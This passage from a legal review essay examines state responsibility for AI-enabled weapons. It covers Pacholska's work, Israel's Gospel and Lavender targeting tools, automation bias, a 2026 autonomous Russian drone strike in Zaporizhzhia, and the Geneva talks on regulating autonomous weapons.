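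Pacholska's later article *Neither Criminal Nor Civil* (2023) is about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but it offers a way around the state-of-mind problem. It starts from the difficulty of prosecuting crimes in the conduct of hostilities. Prosecutors must prove a guilty mind and judge the attacker on the information available before the attack, so many violations cannot be prosecuted. Accountability could widen if states changed the basic principles of criminal law or if state responsibility were enforced. Pacholska pursues the second option, prompted by a 2022 UN General Assembly resolution that called for a mechanism to deal with Russia's wrongful acts.

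In her 2022 article, Pacholska assumed that the Rendulic rule, under which a tribunal judges commanders on the situation as it appeared to them, also applied to states. In 2023 she confined the rule to criminal trials of individuals and proposed a different test for states, which starts from the presumption that the people attacked were civilians. Under this test, an attack on civilians does not conform to the principle of distinction, whatever the attackers intended or knew. But it is an internationally wrongful act only if the state cannot show that a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, would have designated the target as a military objective.

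The practical result may often be the same, since a state can still escape responsibility for a reasonable mistake, but the state would now have to show that its mistake was reasonable. In Variant I, Alpha could no longer rely on its commander having sincerely believed the sentries. It would have to show that a reasonable commander in that position would have taken the villagers for fighters.

This test suits machines much better than a search for intent. A tribunal can ask what a reasonable commander would have made of the same situation, without deciding what the gun "believed". It remains unclear how much information that commander should be assumed to have. A FAWS might register thousands of sensor readings in a second, some of them showing small children, that no human could have read in time. If those readings count as available information, Alpha probably loses. If only what a person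 could have absorbed counts, a state might improve its legal position by giving its commanders less information. Counting all the readings seems preferable, at least where the state has chosen to let the machine decide.

### Armed groups, allies and international organisations

The most recent analysis, Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (Humanitarian Alternatives, 2026), treats attribution as almost routine for a state's own forces. Zigane says that what armies do with AI is attributable to their states under Article 4, and does not discuss machines as agents. For Zigane, the hard cases are those in which someone other than the state's own forces does the fighting.

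If a state supplies AI-enabled weapons to an armed group, Article 8 makes it responsible for the group's use of them only if it controls the group. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control", meaning that the state directed or enforced the violations themselves. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control", which requires only that the state helped to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions. Zigane prefers overall control because opaque algorithms and weak human control make specific direction extremely difficult to prove. But the Court rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. A supplier state can therefore expect to face the stricter test, and AI may make it easier for the state to avoid responsibility under it.

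A state can also be responsible under Article 16 for knowingly helping another state to commit a wrongful act. Zigane thinks American aid to Israel meets the conditions. But this requires a breach by Israel, and Zigane is quick to treat the harm that Israel's use of AI has done to civilians as proof that the attacks were indiscriminate. Pacholska would ask what the attackers had done to verify their targets. Zigane is more useful on who may complain. States owe the fundamental rules of IHL to the whole international community, so any state may invoke a breach and respond with lawful measures, such as suspending arms exports. Alliances and commercial interests make states reluctant to do so.

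International organisations have their own rules on responsibility, which the International Law Commission completed in 2011. Pacholska applies her idea about agents to them in the chapter *Many hands in the black box* (2024). According to the Asser Institute (2023), she reads "agent" to include equipment that an organisation owns, so that it cannot outsource its responsibility. Her case studies are NATO and Frontex, the European Union's border agency. Many people and bodies in such organisations help buy and run an AI system, so it can be very hard to tell who caused the harm.

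The idea is better supported here than it is for states, because the 2011 articles use the word "agent" and define it to include an "entity" as well as a person. It also covers ordinary present-day equipment, whereas in 2022 Pacholska reserved it for a weapon that does not exist. She doubts that organisations will soon deploy lethal AI and is more concerned that their surveillance drones could violate the right to privacy. The state-of-mind problem should matter less in such cases, because a drone can invade someone's privacy whatever its operator believed.

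Even a clear finding of responsibility may do little for the people harmed. In *Beyond retribution* (2024), which is not about AI, Pacholska and Steven van de Put regard repairing harm as no less crucial a function of justice than punishing offenders, and present reparations to individuals as a way to help bring about peace. Such reparations are still rare, and they require a violation. If Pacholska's 2022 reading of distinction is correct, the families of the villagers killed in Variant I have no right to reparations and can only hope for an *ex gratia* payment.

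## AI targeting tools, human control and new rules for autonomous weapons

Most of the AI that armed forces use in targeting only sorts intelligence and recommends targets, and a person decides whether to attack. Pacholska wrote about such decision-support systems with Tal Mimran, Gal Dahan and Lena Trabucco in *Beyond the Headlines*. The Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at West Point, the American military academy, published it on 2 February 2024, four months into the war in Gaza.

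### The Gospel and Fire Factory

The four authors describe several AI tools of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). The best known is the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which helps the IDF's intelligence division identify targets. They do not list the data it uses. They report that an AI tool for finding Hamas missile commanders and anti-tank fighters, which the IDF had already used in 2021, generated 200 possible targets in the current war. The tool does in seconds what would have taken a team of analysts weeks.

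Fire Factory helps plan the strikes. It uses large datasets, including records of targets that officers previously approved, to calculate how much ammunition is needed, propose a timetable, and rank and allocate the targets.

In November 2023 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation of the bombing titled "A Mass Assassination Factory". The four authors reject the label. They think such commentary reflects a misunderstanding of both how armed forces work and what AI can do. They point out that the Gospel only recommends targets, and that a commander may ignore its recommendations and must authorise every target.

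This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Gospel chooses whom to kill. But people who call it a factory also object to the number of targets, and having a commander approve each one does not answer that objection.

Mimran, Pacholska, Dahan and Trabucco concede that there are valid questions about whether anyone can explain the software's results, especially when it proposes people as targets. They say automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting and that training should prepare troops for it. They also expect unexplainable software to affect a state's duty to investigate alleged breaches of IHL, since investigators may be unable to find out why it recommended a target. They write that accountability for battlefield mistakes is "virtually nonexistent", with or without advanced technology. Pacholska often argues that the problem is older than AI, but this offers little reassurance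 about AI.

### Legal review of targeting software

The four authors class the Gospel as a means of warfare rather than a weapon, because it injures nobody by itself. They define a weapon as an offensive capability that can injure people or damage objects. "Means of warfare" is broader and includes equipment, systems and platforms that facilitate military operations, such as a surveillance system that can collect information about possible targets.

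The classification puts the Gospel outside the UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), because the expert group that conducts them deals only with weapon systems that have autonomous functions. Of the Israeli systems in the article, only the missile defences Iron Dome and David's Sling qualify. But the Gospel does fall within the kind of legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires, because that review covers new means and methods of warfare as well as weapons.

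Israel, however, has not joined the protocol, and the four authors doubt that Article 36 is customary law. They turn instead to a general comment in which the UN Human Rights Committee interprets the right to life as calling for similar reviews. They acknowledge that the comment is controversial and does not bind states, so their statement that Israel ought to review the Gospel is more a recommendation than a claim of legal obligation. They also want reviewers to consider human rights law alongside IHL, although Israel and the United States are hesitant about applying the two together in armed conflict.

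A review of this sort has to cover how officers check the tool's recommendations as well as the software itself. The same recommendation may lead to a lawful attack if an officer spends a day checking it and an unlawful one if the officer spends a minute. Lawyers who review the tool before deployment can examine the checking procedure on paper, but they cannot know whether officers will follow it under pressure. And if engineers constantly update military systems, as Klonowska says they do, the lawyers may have approved a version that is no longer in use.

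### Lavender

Two months after the article appeared, +972 and its partner Local Call reported on another Israeli system, Lavender, which recommends people as targets. Their main sources were Israeli intelligence officers. Andersin (2025) uses that report to analyse the system in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, but warns that much of the report is difficult to verify.

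According to the report, engineers trained Lavender on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender then scored other people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to either group. In the first six weeks of the war it generated at least 37,000 recommendations, and its accuracy was about 90%. A companion system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted the IDF when a suspect entered the family home, and in some cases the IDF bombed the house with the family inside. The IDF denies that it uses Lavender to identify or predict who is a terrorist.

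The four authors could not have considered any of this in February 2024. The New York Times revealed Israel's facial recognition programme in Gaza in late March, the Lavender report followed on 3 April and the IDF's statement on 18 June. But some public evidence about the speed of approvals already existed. Andersin quotes an IDF official who said in 2023 that preparing a target used to take hours and now took minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review". The four authors could have weighed that remark when they relied on the commander's freedom to disagree.

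Later accounts describe more than one layer of checking, starting with intelligence analysts who review Lavender's output. In a separate article of April 2024, Mimran and Dahan wrote that the IDF then sends targets to a "target room", where legal advisers, operational advisers and senior intelligence officers examine them. A commander makes the final decision. If every recommendation went through all these stages with enough time at each, it would be fair to describe Lavender as a mere aid, but how much checking took place is disputed.

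At the reported error rate of one in ten, Lavender's 37,000 recommendations would have included about 3,700 people who did not belong on the list. An IDF officer said Lavender sometimes flagged people because their communication patterns resembled those of known fighters. Wolf describes this kind of error, in which software works as designed but still selects a civilian. A reviewer who looks only at the same communication patterns will probably make the same mistake.

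Andersin explains why such a reviewer is likely to accept the machine's recommendation. People tend not to look for information that contradicts an automated recommendation, and studies have found that this risk is greater when time is short. A steady stream of new targets also creates a sense of urgency. Whether someone may lawfully be attacked is a legal judgement about that person's role and conduct, while Lavender produces a probability based on resemblance. Andersin therefore wants commanders to understand the technology better and take enough time to verify each target.

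Andersin also doubts that bombing a whole family is consistent with distinction, proportionality or precautions if nobody has verified each member's status. If the IDF correctly identified a fighter and aimed at that person, the deaths of relatives raise a question of proportionality rather than distinction. But if Lavender picked the wrong person, everyone in the house was a civilian and the attack was the kind of mistake that interests Pacholska.

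Bad data can cause the same result without any fault in the software. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes an American strike on 28 February 2026 that hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed over 156 people, mainly children. A US inquiry found that the school was still flagged as part of a neighbouring military compound, although it had been separate for years. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike likely amounted to a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

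The Minab case supports Pacholska's view that faulty intelligence deserves more attention than killer robots. The mission also had no trouble applying the ordinary duty of verification to a campaign in which, according to Moffett, the American system Maven helped generate over 1,000 targets a day.

### Reasons for keeping a human decision

Mimran, Pacholska, Dahan and Trabucco give three reasons for involving people in targeting decisions. People can catch errors, their involvement makes the public more willing to accept the decisions, and it is crucial for accountability. They add that "glorifying human attributes" while demonising machines is out of touch with reality, so they are not claiming that soldiers generally have better judgement than software.

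A year later, Rosenzweig and Pacholska saw no need for a human to confirm a facial recognition match when the software is more accurate than people. This is in tension with the 2024 position, because legitimacy and accountability remain just as valuable when software improves. Someone who thought them important in 2024 would have reason to keep the human check even if it caught no errors.

The two articles differ partly because they consider different tasks. Rosenzweig and Pacholska assume that the person on the list is a lawful target and ask only whether the software has identified the right person. With the Gospel, the officer must also judge whether the target is lawful, and a better camera or matching algorithm does not help with that. The articles also have different co-authors, and Pacholska may not have held each view equally firmly.

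Pacholska's own theory of state responsibility makes the accountability argument weaker than it appears in the 2024 article. If a commander's decision to deploy a weapon is enough to make the state responsible, the state remains responsible when nobody approves the individual target. Human approval is then useful mainly as evidence, because investigators can ask the officer what they checked and why. That is still a considerable advantage over having only software to examine. Neither article settles whether it justifies keeping a slow check that catches few errors.

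### The 2023 chapter and meaningful human control

Pacholska set out her general position on such weapons in *Autonomous weapons* (2023), a chapter in a handbook on law and technology. According to the Asser Institute (2023), she argues that existing international law, "if duly applied", is more than sufficient to attribute responsibility for today's weapons with autonomous functions. She also objects to the habit of asking whether a weapon can comply with IHL, because this treats the weapon like a soldier and blurs the rules, which bind the armed forces that use it.

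The wording can change what investigators examine. Suppose a drone attacks a bus and they ask whether the drone complied with the principle of distinction. They will study its sensors and code, and may stop there if the software behaved as designed. If they ask instead whether the commander could lawfully send that drone to that road at that hour, they must also find out what the commander knew about its limits. The technical facts remain relevant, and an Article 36 review must examine them, but the duty to comply with the principle belongs to people.

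Many supporters of stricter rules speak of "meaningful human control", the idea that humans must keep a substantial role in decisions to use force. People disagree about what that role involves. Some would require a person to approve each target, while others would accept limits on where, when and against what a weapon may operate.

If IHL's duties fall on commanders, as Pacholska argues, then commanders need enough control to carry out those duties. A naval gun that shoots at missiles over open sea may need very little supervision, but the same gun would need much more beside a village. This reasoning does not require a person to approve every attack. People who believe that a machine should never choose to kill a human being, however reliable it is, therefore want a new rule rather than a better application of the existing ones.

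The Asser Institute reports that Pacholska sees "immense intrinsic value" in civil society's part in debates about autonomous weapons, but wants the discussion to avoid demonising the technology unnecessarily. She and Trabucco tried to broaden the debate in April 2024 with a week of articles on the international law blog Opinio Juris. In their introduction, *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trabucco and Pacholska, 2024), they describe public debate as highly polarised and academic research as often siloed. They also say it is still unclear what "responsible AI" means in practice.

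The contributors included Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who proposed a five-tier scale of risk, and Jimena Viveros, who argued that AI-powered drone swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey wrote about the lack of regulation of decision-support systems. Trabucco and Pacholska themselves identify the risk of unintended engagements as the central issue in responsible military AI, which fits Pacholska's long-standing interest in mistakes. Tsvetelina van Benthem's article is about this risk.

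### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. RBC-Ukraine first reported two dead and nine wounded that day, and did not mention AI. The death toll rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. In August The New York Times reported that the drone had been choosing its target without human help. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at a Washington think tank, calling this the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians.

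Ukrainian investigators think operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to look for propane tanks and pick one. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded beside people running for shelter.

Meduza, in *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone...* (2026), summarises the evidence for autonomy. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six transmitted no radio signals. Each carried a small Nvidia computer costing a few hundred dollars. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said its code showed which kinds of object it had learned to attack. All of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The Times reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article did not show that of the drone that killed the three civilians.

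News reports called the drone "fully autonomous", but it seems to fit Pacholska's definition of an ordinary autonomous weapon system (AWS), which she wrote before the strike. Humans chose the petrol station and trained the software to recognise a category of object, and nobody has reported that the drone could rewrite its own rules in flight. It had no antenna, so nobody could call it off after launch. Even a cheap weapon that cannot learn can evidently share this feature with her hypothetical fully autonomous weapon system (FAWS).

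The first legal question about the strike is whether the petrol station was a military objective, which has little to do with AI. If it was not, sending the drone there breached the principle of distinction, whichever tank it hit. Moffett thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets likely amounts to a war crime. If the station was supplying the Ukrainian army and was a lawful target, the three deaths were incidental. Lawyers would then ask whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive, and whether using a better-tested weapon in a city was a feasible precaution.

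The immediate cause of the deaths also seems to have been poor navigation rather than a mistaken choice of target. According to Ukraine, Russian forces had been testing these drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, so they knew or should have known how the drones behaved among buildings, even though Russia might call the poor navigation a technical error. On Pacholska's account, the decision to launch was Russia's own conduct because its soldiers made that decision. The responsible state is therefore easy to identify if the investigators are right about the facts.

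### The case for new rules

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same strike. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". International law governs human decisions, the argument goes, but a machine-learning weapon can behave in ways its designers did not foresee, and in a swarm the choice to attack may emerge from many machines at once. Once jamming cuts a drone's radio link, nobody may ever learn what its sensors detected. A commander who launches a weapon is unlikely to face prosecution if it kills in a way nobody could foresee.

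The point about prosecution is probably right, but the state can be responsible without a conviction. By Pacholska's reasoning, a weapon's unpredictability even makes the state's breach easier to establish, because the commander should not have used such a weapon. The operators in Zaporizhzhia also chose more than a category of target, if reports that they sent the drone to a specific petrol station are correct.

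Castellanos-Jankiewicz is more persuasive about evidence. If a drone destroys itself and its records, investigators may be unable to show whether it hit the wrong object because of bad data, a software fault or a reckless order. In 2023, Pacholska proposed that under a future compensation mechanism the state would have to show that its mistake was reasonable. This would help, because missing records would then count against the state that launched the drone, but no court is obliged to adopt the proposal. A treaty could require states to keep records and to test weapons in the conditions where they will use them.

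Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build these systems to be liable, but the UN experts' latest text assigns them no responsibility. State responsibility cannot make them liable because it concerns states, and Pacholska's claim that existing law is sufficient does not address their liability.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz objects to framing the issue in legal terms. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Schwarz writes that work on responsible military AI focuses largely on compliance with IHL and other legal requirements, although lawful conduct is not necessarily ethical. Schwarz sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must be able to answer to those they harm as human beings rather than as data points. Schwarz wants governments to ask whether their present course is likely to make the future more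 violent.

None of this refutes Pacholska's legal claim, but her method tends to miss moral problems that can remain even when each attack is lawful. IHL judges attacks largely one at a time, and a system that proposes 1,000 targets a day could greatly increase the killing even if commanders verified every target. Her Variant I is another example, since Alpha kills the villagers without breaking any rule. The legal analysis can end there, but it would be strange to say that Alpha has nothing to answer for morally.

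### The Geneva decision

In her 2022 article, Pacholska thought a comprehensive ban on autonomous weapons unlikely. The latest test of that forecast was a CCW review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Midway through the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express.

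The New Indian Express reports that on 21 November the states agreed to open a path towards an international agreement regulating such weapons. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

Pacholska's forecast has therefore held up so far. It would remain correct if the states agreed to restrict some autonomous weapons and regulate others without banning them all. Rules that apply only to autonomous weapons would not cover the Gospel and Lavender, which only recommend targets.
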